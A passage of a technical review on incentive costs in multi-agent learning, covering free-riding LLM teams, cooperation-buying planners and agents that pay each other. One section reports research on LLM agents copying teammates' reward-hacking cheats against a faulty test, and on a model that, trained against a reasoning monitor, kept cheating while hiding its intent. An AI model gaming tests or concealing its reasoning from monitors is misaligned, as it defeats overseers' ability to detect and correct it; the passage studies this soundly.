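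Limiting messages is riskier when each agent knows something the others don't. *TeamGym* (2026), a training environment for such teams, set separate token limits on private notes, messages and transcripts. Of the three, the message limit was most strongly related to the team's success.

### How a hidden price produces free-riding

A training method can also unintentionally penalize communication. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of agents in which one plans and the other carries out the reasoning. An existing training method for such pairs divides each conversation's effect on learning by its number of turns. If one conversation reaches the right answer in two turns and another in four, each turn counts for a half in the first and a quarter in the second, so, other things being equal, training reinforces each turn of the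 shorter conversation twice as strongly.

One easy way to shorten a conversation is for an agent to stop contributing. The reasoning agent began to return blanks or repeat what the planner had said, and its influence on the next step fell almost to zero. (For wrong answers, dividing by turns discourages short conversations more than long ones. The paper states the opposite, but its own inequality implies this.)

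Zhang and colleagues removed the division and added a reward for steps that influence what follows. They also rewarded the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that work was misleading. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven mathematics tests was 52.0 for the lazy team, 55.1 for a single trained agent and 58.4 for the repaired team. Restoring only the division lowered the repaired team's score on all four tests they checked, in one case from 62.5 to 55.

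Bonuses, by contrast, can encourage unnecessary work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes coordinators that launch useless agents to collect a bonus for parallel work. A designer can instead reward messages for their content, as *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) does for useful statements and requests.

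### A public goods game for language models

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, set up a public goods problem, like the one in Cleanup, for language models that answer in a fixed order. Each model sees either the previous answer or all earlier ones, and the last model's answer is the team's. The reward for model *i* is

Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n) · C − P · [C < B] + γ · (cᵢ/B) · C

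Here ℓᵢ is the cost of the model's contribution, measured for example in tokens, and cᵢ is that contribution's score. C is the score of the final answer and n is the number of models. Each model gets a share ρ/n of the joint result and receives a penalty P if C falls below a threshold B. The last term is a bonus, weighted by γ, that grows with both the model's own score and the team's.

The preprint *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) gives its training coefficients as ρ = 1.8, γ = 1.5, P = 1.5 and B = 0.85. With three models, each receives 0.6 for every extra unit of joint score. If producing that unit costs a model 0.8, it does better to free-ride, even though the team's shared return would rise by 1.8. The bonus removes this incentive. When the joint score is 0.9, an extra unit of a model's own score raises its bonus by about 1.6.

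Liang and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no model can gain by changing its choice at any point in the sequence, if three conditions hold:

- ρ > n · max ℓ′(c_max)
- γ > max [ℓ′(c_max) · B − ρ/n] / (c_min/B)
- P > [max ℓ′(c_max) + γ · c_max/B + ρ/n] · (c_max − c_min)

The lowest and highest possible scores are c_min and c_max, and ℓ′(c_max) is the cost per unit of improvement at the highest score. The maximum is taken over the models. In this equilibrium every model contributes and the team reaches its threshold. The proof assumes that the cost per unit of improvement rises steadily with quality. It also assumes that every model contributes at least a little, because a language model always produces some output.

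The first condition requires each model's share of a joint improvement to exceed the cost of even its most costly improvement. If contributions add up, as they do in the preprint's proof, no model then has an incentive to free-ride, even without the bonus. The theorem therefore excludes cases like the one above, where an improvement costs 0.8 and returns 0.6. For any threshold up to 1, the second condition holds even with γ at zero. The preprint also gives a numerical example in which the first model contributes 0.267 and the other two contribute 1. In the proof, every model contributes the maximum, so the example must fall outside the theorem's conditions.

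The experiments used three small models: SmolLM2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The table compares the teams with the best single model on each test, given worked examples in its prompt:

| | HumanEval (code) | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.6 | 70 | 92 |
| Team, each sees the previous answer | 67.1 | 75 | 95 |
| Team, each sees all earlier answers | 73.8 | 69 | 93 |

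Each team beat the best single model on two tests and lost on the third. The margins are small, and the MMLU sample had only 100 questions, so a five-point lead there means five more correct answers.

Liang and colleagues compared teams with and without the game reward, and here it made a larger difference. Three copies of Qwen3 that saw all earlier answers scored 95 on arithmetic with the reward and 74 without it. A single copy scored 89 without worked examples and 92 with them, so the reward mostly recovered points lost by passing answers along a chain. The order of the models also mattered. Teams that ended with the smallest model scored 44 to 56 on MMLU, while all the others scored 69 to 78.

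The experiments did not test the parts of the reward separately, so they give little evidence about the effect of the cost term itself. The reward trained a small network that chose settings for each language model, such as its maximum output length and how randomly it picks words, but it did not train the language models themselves. Free-riding in these experiments therefore means that a model was given poor settings, not that it decided to leave the work to others.

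### Penalties that come too late or too weakly

A cost term can be too weak to change much. In the landmark task, agents still used 89% of channels when λ was 0.5. A cost term can also come too late, as the delayed inequality charge of Hughes and colleagues did.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the related question of whether rejecting one agent's cheat stops its teammates from copying it. Agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules, and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. This reduced copying only from 96% to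 68%.

These experiments tested the effect of rejecting cheats, not of a trained cost term. The models' weights stayed fixed, so no agent learned from being penalised, and the penalty in the audit line fell on a teammate. Still, the results show why a late response may fail. Even a rejected cheat gave other agents working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. Warnings from honest teammates also worked better before the system had approved a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

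Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Penalties applied during training can also fail by making misbehaviour harder to detect. Vaid cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's reasoning for signs of cheating, and the monitor's verdict became part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

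## A planner that pays for cooperation and counts the expense

Someone who does not control how agents are built may still be able to pay them for cooperating or fine them for defecting. The cost term then applies to the payer and discourages it from buying cooperation at any price. An *incentive* is the reward or fine that reaches the agent, and the *incentive cost* is what the payer loses by giving it.

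### Anticipating the next learning step

Baumann and colleagues gave their games a planner, which observes the players' actions and then adds a positive or negative number to each player's reward. Its objective is to maximise expected social welfare, V, which excludes the numbers the planner adds.

Ordinary policy-gradient learning fails here because the gradient of V with respect to the planner's parameters is zero. The planner pays after the players have acted, so the payment cannot change welfare in that round. It changes only what the players learn, and therefore how they act later.

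Baumann and colleagues instead have the planner anticipate each player's next learning step. Let θᵢ be the parameters of player *i*'s policy and θₚ those of the planner's. Vᵢ is the player's expected return from the game, and Vᵢᵖ is the payment it can expect from the planner. A player that follows its gradient with step size ηᵢ changes its parameters by

Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to θᵢ. If the steps are small, welfare after all the players have learned is approximately

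V + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢV

In this expression only Vᵢᵖ depends on the planner, so the gradient with respect to θₚ is

Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) · ∇ᵢV

Each player contributes a product of three factors. The first, the step size ηᵢ, is how far the player moves for a given push. The second, ∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ, is how much a change in the planner's parameters alters that push. The third, ∇ᵢV, is how much the group gains when the player moves in a given direction. The planner therefore raises a payment when doing so steers a player towards behaviour that helps the group.

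To account for the expense, the planner subtracts α‖Vᵖ‖ from the welfare it anticipates. Here ‖Vᵖ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared expected payments. The full update is

Δθₚ = ηₚ [ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ) · ∇ᵢV − α ∇ₚ‖Vᵖ‖ ]

The players' step size appears in the welfare part but not in the cost part, so α has to be small when the players learn slowly.

### Why spending falls towards zero

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players cooperate with probabilities *x* and *y*, welfare is 2 + 2*x* + 2*y*. Suppose both probabilities equal *x*, and the planner can either give a bonus for each cooperative act or impose a fine for each defection. A bonus of 1 and a fine of 1 encourage cooperation equally, because each raises the payoff from cooperating by 1 relative to defecting. But the planner would give each player a bonus with probability *x*, and would impose a fine with probability 1 − *x*.

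In the experiments, each player had a single parameter that set its chance of cooperating through an S-shaped curve, so learning slowed down near 0% and 100%. The step size was 0.01 and α was 0.0002. With these values, the formula gives the following gains and costs for one unit of either incentive used alone, in ten-thousandths of a point:

| Chance that each player cooperates | Anticipated welfare gain | Cost of a bonus | Cost of a fine |
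|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 0.039 | 2.8 | 0.028 |

At 25% cooperation, where the players started, a bonus costs a third as much as a fine. At 99%, a bonus costs about 70 times the benefit it brings, while the benefit of a fine still just covers its cost.

The planner in the experiment first rewarded cooperation. Once the players cooperated with high probability, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on punishing defection. Since few defections remained to punish, its spending per round fell towards zero.

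However, the cost term as printed measures the *net* payment each player can expect, so bonuses and fines can cancel out. If a player cooperates three times in four, a bonus of 1 for cooperating and a fine of 3 for defecting give an expected payment of zero, and the planner incurs no cost. Charging for the absolute size of each payment would prevent this.

### Results with the planner on and off

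Baumann and colleagues ran each game ten times for 4,000 episodes, with payments and fines capped at 3. They then switched the planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000 episodes. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation at the end of each phase:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
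| After switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

With the planner on, welfare came within 0.04 of its maximum of 6 in all three games. Players also reached a high rate of cooperation in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

The switch-off results follow from greed and fear. In Stag Hunt, a player whose partner cooperates does best to cooperate too, so the planner only has to get both players past the halfway point. In the other two games, players return to defection once the fines stop because greed remains. The Chicken figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. Because greed in Chicken is only half as large as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, many players were probably still moving toward defection when the runs ended, and a longer run would have given a lower figure.

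Two variants made the planner's task harder. In the *revenue-neutral* variant, the planner could only move reward from one player to the other. In the *estimated-value* variant, it had to estimate expected returns from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard planner: mutual cooperation | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
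| Average payment per round | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Revenue-neutral: mutual cooperation | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Average payment per round | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Estimated values: mutual cooperation | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |
| Average payment per round | 3.31 | 2.65 | 4.89 |

The revenue-neutral planner did worst in Stag Hunt. The standard deviation there was 45 points, which is what seven successful runs and three complete failures would produce. Redistribution is sufficient in principle. If a lone defector has to give the cooperator slightly more than 1 point, cooperating becomes dominant in all three games, and the cap allows transfers three times that size. In the failed runs, the planner therefore seems not to have learned the right transfer in time. Baumann and colleagues suggest instead that Stag Hunt calls for making mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less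 so, which redistribution cannot do.

The estimated-value results matter more for practical use because a real planner would rarely know exact expected returns. The planner using estimated values spent four to eleven times as much as the standard one and got less cooperation in every game, even though it had access to the players' policy parameters. Baumann and colleagues propose inferring these parameters from the players' actions but leave testing to future work.

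The paper reports only one value of α, with no run at zero, so it does not show how much the cost term contributed to the decline in spending. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to a harder game with α = 0.000000015, about 13,000 times smaller. Two agents collected coins on a small grid, and an agent lost 2 points whenever the other took a coin of its colour. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, cooperation was somewhat above the selfish baseline but varied greatly, and in one run an agent ended up worse off than if both had been selfish. Baumann did not compare this with other values of α either.

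### The price of an outcome when nobody can be fined

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study the least an outside planner must actually pay to get a desired outcome in a game, in *K-Implementation*, first published in 2004. The planner cannot change the rules, forbid actions or take money from the players. It can only promise payments that depend on what everyone does, and the players trust it to keep its word. It can assume only that players avoid *dominated* actions. An action is dominated if another is never worse and is sometimes better.

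An outside party can influence agents' choices by promising payments that it never has to make. In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one earns 6, and an agent alone on the slow one earns 4. If they share, each earns 3 on the fast provider or 2 on the slow one. The outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow one is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. They therefore choose different providers, and the outside party owes neither payment.

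For a single desired outcome *z*, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible payment is

k(z) = Σᵢ (the most player *i* could gain by deviating from *z* alone)

The price is zero exactly when *z* is an equilibrium. For mutual cooperation, each player's gain from deviating is greed, so the price is 2 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Chicken and 0 in Stag Hunt. Fear adds nothing to the price, because the party removes it by promising to compensate anyone who cooperates with a defector, and it doesn't have to pay that compensation if both players cooperate.

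This matches the switch-off experiment, in which cooperation lasted only in the game where sustaining it requires no payment. It also shows that a planner that can only pay must spend 2 points per round for as long as it wants cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas one that can fine defectors spends almost nothing once defection is rare.

The theorem assumes that players understand the promises. Agents that learn by trial and error respond only to payments they have experienced, so getting them to cooperate can cost more than k(z) while they learn. Calculating the price also requires knowing the players' payoffs. When several outcomes would be acceptable, finding the cheapest set of promises is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies the theorem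 to transport, with payments that make the desired choice dominant for every agent.

### Learning from what the players do next

Baumann and colleagues' planner predicts how the players will respond to its payments. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the planner see the response before it learns. Their method, MetaGrad, repeats four steps:

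1. The agents play an episode under the current incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy.
3. The updated agents play a new episode.
4. The planner traces welfare in the new episode back through the agents' updates to its own parameters, and adjusts the incentives.

The planner maximises welfare minus ψ, the incentive cost. In the main test, ψ was simply the sum of all incentives paid.

That test was Escape Room, the lever game that Hua and colleagues also used. Leaving the room earns an agent 10, and pulling the lever costs 1. The planner could pay each agent between 0 and 2. With five agents and two lever-pullers needed, the best result is about 26: 30 for the three who leave, minus 2 for pulling the lever, minus slightly more than 2 in payments. MetaGrad reached this optimum and the optimum of about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. In the five-agent game it paid almost exactly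 k(z), because a lever-puller could gain 1 by refusing. Yang and colleagues found that in a two-agent version, the lever-puller received slightly more than 1 in most episodes, while payments to the agent that left fell to zero.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning planner failed at this task in seven of eight runs, and the one successful run used the same random seed as the search for its settings. In the episode when the planner gives an incentive, its reward reflects the expense but not the benefit, which comes only after the agents have learned. Incentives below 1 also have no effect in Escape Room, so trying them gives the planner no evidence that larger ones would work. Yang and colleagues also tried Baumann and colleagues' planner on a two-agent Escape Room. It learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became unstable, so they stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

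The objective gives ψ a fixed weight of 1, but Yang and colleagues in effect tuned the weight on cost by training the cost part with a separate optimiser and step size. They searched 128 random combinations of settings and chose a step size of 0.0000603 for the cost part, about a thirteenth of the one for the welfare part. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients to roughly the same size, so the ratio between the two step sizes acts much like α.

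MetaGrad also did well in Cleanup, where it paid one agent to clean while the other collected apples. In a simulated economy, it set income tax rates and shared the revenue equally among the agents. Its reward was productivity multiplied by equality, and it beat both an ordinary learning planner and US federal tax rates. One run showed a weakness of looking only one update ahead. Early in training, the planner taxed skilled agents so heavily that incomes became almost equal. This raised its reward at once, but productivity then collapsed as agents stopped working for income. The planner later changed its rates and productivity recovered.

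MetaGrad uses the agents' policy parameters and gradients, as does the standard version of Baumann and colleagues' planner. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, study a payer with much less information. It pays a single learning agent, sees only which action the agent chooses under each set of incentives, and uses those choices to estimate how much each action is worth to the agent. They prove that the payer's average loss, compared with a payer that knows all the expected rewards, shrinks towards zero over time. The proof requires the agent's own mistakes to become rare enough and does not cover several agents in a social dilemma.

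### The cheapest way to reach a required level of cooperation

Research on evolutionary games avoids α by reversing the question. The designer states how much cooperation is required and looks for the incentive that achieves it at the lowest expected cost. Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives in finite populations*, study this for N individuals who copy one another. An individual compares its payoff with someone else's and switches to the other's behaviour with probability

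1 / (1 + e^(−β × the other's payoff advantage))

The parameter β is the *intensity of selection*. At β = 0, individuals copy others with probability 1/2 regardless of success, and at high β they nearly always copy whoever is doing better. New behaviour appears so rarely that the population usually consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors.

In their main example, cooperating means paying *c* to give someone else *b*. An institution either adds θ to each cooperator's payoff or subtracts θ from each defector's. To make cooperation prevail at least a fraction ω of the time in the long run, θ must be at least

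θ₀ = c + b/(N − 1) + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β)

The first two terms are a cooperator's payoff disadvantage. If ω is one half, the last term is zero and the incentive only has to cancel that disadvantage. Higher targets need a larger incentive, but in large populations the difference is small. With b = 1.8, c = 1, β = 1 and N = 50, θ₀ is 1.05 for 70% cooperation and 1.13 for 99%. With N = 3, these values rise to 2.32 and 4.20.

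A larger incentive can cost less in total than the smallest sufficient one. When β exceeds a critical value (about 5.75 for N = 3), total cost rises with the incentive θ, then falls, then rises again. If the institution uses rewards and β = 10, an incentive of 1.94 is enough for 70% cooperation and has an expected cost of 26.4. An incentive of 2.16 brings cooperation to 99.5% and costs 25.6. The institution pays more per cooperator but for less time, because the population settles sooner.

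Duong and Han also prove that rewards cost less than punishments when θ is below the cooperator's disadvantage, and more when θ is above it. Any target over 50% needs an incentive above that level, so punishment is cheaper for these targets if taking away a point costs the institution as much as giving one. This agrees with the shift from bonuses to fines in Baumann and colleagues' experiment.

However, the model counts spending only while cooperators and defectors are both present, although a reward scheme would have to keep paying every member once everyone cooperates. The quantity k(z) measures that continuing expense. Including it would make rewards look even worse next to punishments, and could reverse the finding that a larger reward can be cheaper.

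An institution can also combine reward and punishment. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, analyse a scheme that, in each generation, either rewards all cooperators or punishes all defectors, whichever costs less. If the two are equally efficient, the scheme switches from reward to punishment when half the population cooperates, the same point as in the worked example for the planner. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022) shows that combining the two can secure the same level of cooperation at lower cost. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, examine a related scheme in which the institution pays rewards only while the number of cooperators is below a threshold.

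The 2025 analysis extends the formula for the smallest sufficient incentive to games with any payoffs. In a large population, the required incentive approaches the average of greed and fear. With Baumann and colleagues' payoffs, that average is 1 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 for Stag Hunt, whereas a flat charge has to exceed 1 in both games to make cooperation dominant. The evolutionary requirement is weaker because cooperation only has to prevail most of the time, so a population can pass through a stretch where defecting has the higher payoff. In simulations of Stag Hunt, the total cost rose to a peak, then dropped sharply, which Duong and colleagues attribute to incentives becoming less necessary once most of the population cooperates.

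These formulas let a designer state a target directly instead of choosing α, but they require knowing the payoffs, the population size and β. They also describe imitation between individuals with two fixed behaviours, so the values they give do not apply to neural networks that learn by gradient steps.

The evolutionary models also give the institution a budget from outside. Duong and Han point out that raising this budget is itself a social dilemma, because each member benefits from the incentives whether or not it helps pay for them.

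## Agents that reward each other at a cost

Agents can also reward each other directly, without a planner. Each has a selfish incentive to do so, because a partner that cooperates raises the giver's own return. The cost term then applies to every agent that gives rewards, and it discourages rewards that don't raise the giver's return.

### How an agent learns to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). A LIO agent learns an ordinary policy and, separately, an *incentive function*, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and what all the others have just done, and outputs a reward for each other agent. These rewards cannot be negative, so LIO agents cannot fine each other. They were capped at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games, enough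 to outweigh what a recipient loses by cooperating.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each gets its reward from the environment plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to raise this combined reward.
3. The agents play a second episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise

own environment return in the second episode − α · L

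Here L is the sum of all the incentives the agent gave in the first episode, with later ones discounted.

A LIO agent maximises only its own return, unlike MetaGrad's planner. It will reward other agents for any behaviour that helps it, whether or not the group gains.

The second episode serves the same purpose as in MetaGrad. To find out whether a larger incentive would benefit the giver, the algorithm multiplies how far the incentive shifts the recipient's updated policy by how much that shift adds to the giver's return, then sums the products over all recipients. Yang and colleagues also tried a variant that used one episode for both purposes. In that variant, the giver received a lower return and gave the recipient more reward than necessary.

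The first of the two quantities depends on the recipient's policy parameters, which a real agent would rarely have access to. A decentralised version of LIO estimates these parameters from the recipient's past actions and then simulates the recipient's next update. This version also solved the Escape Room game described below, though more slowly. It still requires each agent to have access to the others' observations and rewards.

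### Which part of the agent bears the cost

The reward that a LIO agent gives away adds to the recipient's reward without reducing the reward that trains the giver's own policy. The cost of giving appears only in step 4, where it shapes the incentive function.

Yang and colleagues argue that the cost belongs in the incentive function's objective because only that function decides what rewards to give. Suppose a harvester in Cleanup rewards its partner for cleaning. If the cost were subtracted from the reward that trains the harvester's policy, the policy would score worse whenever the partner cleaned. It could respond only by changing how the harvester moves, even though the incentive function chose what to give the partner. The argument applies only when the policy and the incentive function are separate. If giving a reward is one of the policy's actions, the policy should bear the cost,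 as it does in the methods Yang and colleagues compared with LIO.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that can fine each other. A rule separate from the agents' policies decides whom to fine and how heavily. An agent that punishes at full strength loses *c*, the agent it fines loses δ, and both losses enter the rewards that train their policies. The paper tests the method in a repeated public goods game where five agents each either keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which is tripled and split equally among all five. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point and so loses 0.4. If the other four agents would each fine it δ for keeping the point, contributing gives the higher reward when δ exceeds 0.1, because the total fine of 4δ is then more than 0.4.

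The punisher's cost *c* drops out of this calculation, since an agent spends the same on fining others whether or not it contributes. In the experiments, *c* still affected cooperation when fines were small, even though the policy had no control over it. At δ = 0.2 the agents cooperated fully only if *c* was 0.4 or less, while at δ = 0.3 and above they cooperated at every value of *c* up to 1.4. Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to weak deterrence combined with a high cost that made cooperation harder to learn.

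### What LIO achieved

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in three games. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Escape Room is the lever game in which an agent gets 10 for leaving and −1 for pulling the lever.

| Game | α | Best possible total | Total with LIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | −2 | near −2 |
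| Escape Room, two agents, one at the lever | 1 | 9 | near 9 |
| Escape Room, three agents, two at the levers | 1 | 8 | near 8 |
| Cleanup, two agents | 0.0001 | not known | close to centralised training on joint reward |

The first two games had 20 runs each and Cleanup had five. In Escape Room, ordinary policy-gradient learners ended with a negative total reward because they either stayed put or rushed to a closed door. When these learners had an extra action for sending a reward, some runs succeeded, but results varied widely. LIO also solved a version with five agents and three lever-pullers.

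By the end of training in Escape Room, the winner still rewarded the agents at the lever, but they had learned to give the winner almost nothing because rewarding it brought them no benefit. A cost term should make agents selective in this way, but without a run that omits the term, it is unclear how much of the selectivity the term caused.

In Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Selfish pairs also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. Both selfish and inequity-averse pairs did worse than LIO.

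Yang and colleagues tested which actions the harvester rewarded by pairing it with scripted partners at several points during training. One partner cleaned waste, one fired the cleaning beam and missed, and one only moved around in the river. In several of these tests, the harvester gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 episodes it was rewarding misses too, probably because its real partner had stopped missing and it had forgotten the difference. The cost term could do little to prevent this because it penalizes only the incentives an agent actually gives in training, and rewards for an action that hardly ever happens add almost nothing to the penalty.

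### Too large, too small and hard to compare

Yang and colleagues call α a sensitive parameter. The cost pushes incentives towards zero from the first update, but their benefit appears only once recipients respond to them. If α is too large, the incentives disappear before the giver has learned what they can achieve. If α is zero, nothing discourages an agent from giving incentives that serve no purpose. Yang and colleagues found that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, but they report no results showing how quickly performance drops at higher or lower values.

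The α of 1 in Escape Room is not on the same scale as the α in Cleanup, although it is ten thousand times larger. In Escape Room, a separate Adam optimiser trained the cost part, with a step size of 0.0001 compared with 0.001 for the rest of the incentive function. The ratio of the two step sizes therefore set the weight on cost, as in MetaGrad, and almost any positive α would have produced the same steps.

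In the Prisoner's Dilemma α was zero. That experiment shows that two LIO agents can learn to cooperate when paying is free.

### How large α can be in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game, but their proof also leaves out the cost term. Restoring it gives an upper limit on α.

Let the giver pay *c* when the recipient cooperates and *d* when it defects. Let θ be the recipient's probability of cooperating and *a* its learning rate. The game repeats indefinitely with discount factor γ, so one point per round is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total.

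Cooperating costs the recipient 1 point per round, whatever the giver does. Its learning step is therefore

new θ = θ + a(c − d − 1)/(1 − γ)

Raising *c* by one unit raises the new θ by a/(1 − γ). The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 points per round to the giver, or 2/(1 − γ) in total, so the benefit of raising *c* is the product of the two:

2a/(1 − γ)²

The giver pays *c* in a fraction θ of the rounds of the first episode. Raising *c* by one unit therefore adds αθ/(1 − γ) to the cost. The incentive for cooperation grows only if the benefit is larger than this, which means

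α < 2a/((1 − γ)θ)

The condition always holds when α is zero, which is the case the published proof covers. The incentive an agent gives for defection shrinks at any α, because rewarding defection incurs a cost for the giver and makes its partner less cooperative.

The table gives the largest α at which the incentive still grows:

| Learning rate *a* | Discount γ | θ = 10% | θ = 50% | θ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
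| 0.005 | 0.99 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When the recipient learns slowly, giving incentives is worthwhile only if α is small, because each incentive changes the recipient's behaviour very little before the giver compares benefit with cost. A shorter horizon has the same effect. The largest workable α also falls as cooperation spreads, because the giver has to give incentives more often.

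This last feature can prevent cooperation from settling. With *a* = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.3, the incentive grows when θ, the recipient's probability of cooperating, is below two-thirds and shrinks when θ is above it. Once the incentive falls below 1, the recipient no longer gains by cooperating and θ starts to drop. The incentive begins to recover when θ falls below two-thirds, but θ keeps falling until the incentive is back above 1. The equations are those of a weight on a frictionless spring, so θ oscillates around two-thirds without settling.

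Yang and colleagues measure cost by the plain sum of incentives so that it has the same units as reward. Like any fixed coefficient, α must still be adjusted to the scale of the rewards. If every payoff shrinks tenfold, an α that used to work may eliminate the incentives. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO cooperated well in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs but deteriorated when the payoffs were rescaled. They attribute this to incentives whose learned size is tied to the scale of reward. A fixed cap has a similar weakness, because an incentive of at most 3 can overcome a greed of 1 but not of 10.

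The bound is too high for the agents in the actual experiments because their episodes lasted only five rounds. One point per round was therefore worth about 4.9 in total rather than 100. With *a* = 0.001, this lowers the limit at full cooperation from 0.2 to about 0.01.

Neural-network policies also learn slowly when they are already close to certain. If a single parameter sets θ through an S-shaped curve, the limit becomes

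α < 2aθ(1 − θ)²/(1 − γ)

which shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1. With *a* = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.025 at 50% cooperation and 0.0018 at 90%. Any positive α will then eventually reduce the payments to a partner that nearly always cooperates. Whether cooperation survives depends on how much the partner still explores. Yang and colleagues kept 10% of actions random at the end of training in the two-agent Escape Room and 30% in the three-agent version, and they suggest that enough continued exploration keeps incentives correct.

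### A tenth of the price, and the full price

In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), an agent can reward another agent, punish it or leave it alone. The recipient receives the full reward or punishment, and the giver loses a tenth of that amount. The researchers settled on this cost factor of 0.1, which they report is low enough that agents still give incentives and high enough to keep incentives from proliferating.

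The factor of 0.1 can't be compared directly with LIO's 0.0001. LIO's benefit passes through one learning step of the recipient, so it is multiplied by the small learning rate *a*. Dong and colleagues use Q-learning, which doesn't multiply its estimate of an incentive's value by a learning rate. They also give incentives a longer horizon than ordinary actions, with discount factors of 0.995 and 0.95 respectively.

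In one comparison, Dong and colleagues ran LIO's own implementation with its cost coefficient α raised to 0.1, a thousand times its usual setting in Cleanup. In Cleanup with three agents and Harvest with ten, LIO performed worse than their discrete-incentive method, even when their method lacked the extra training term described below. They suggest this is because continuous incentives are harder to search through. The larger α could equally be responsible, since LIO with its usual settings had learned to cooperate in the three-agent game.

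Dong and colleagues, like LIO, exclude the incentives an agent receives from the objective that trains it to give incentives. When they included them, agents learned to reward each other regardless of what anyone was doing, and performance fell in every game. If giving an incentive costs the giver a tenth of its value, two agents that give each other an incentive of 1 both gain a net 0.9 without producing anything.

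Charging the full price removes that profit. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, take LIO's equations and deduct every incentive from the giver's own reward. For two players that start out identical, they prove that mutual cooperation is guaranteed if

a(R − S)/(1 − γ) ≥ 1

and that the probability of cooperating does not converge to 1 otherwise. With LIO's payoffs R − S is 2, so at γ = 0.99 the learning rate has to be at least 0.005. The bound derived above gives the same number when α and θ are both 1.

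The true requirement is probably stricter. When Sun and colleagues differentiate the expected payment, they treat the recipient's new probability of cooperating as fixed. A larger incentive also makes that probability rise, so the giver has to pay more often. Counting this, and noting that the incentive must stay at T − R or above to hold the recipient at full cooperation, changes the condition to

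a(2R − T − S)/(1 − γ) ≥ 1

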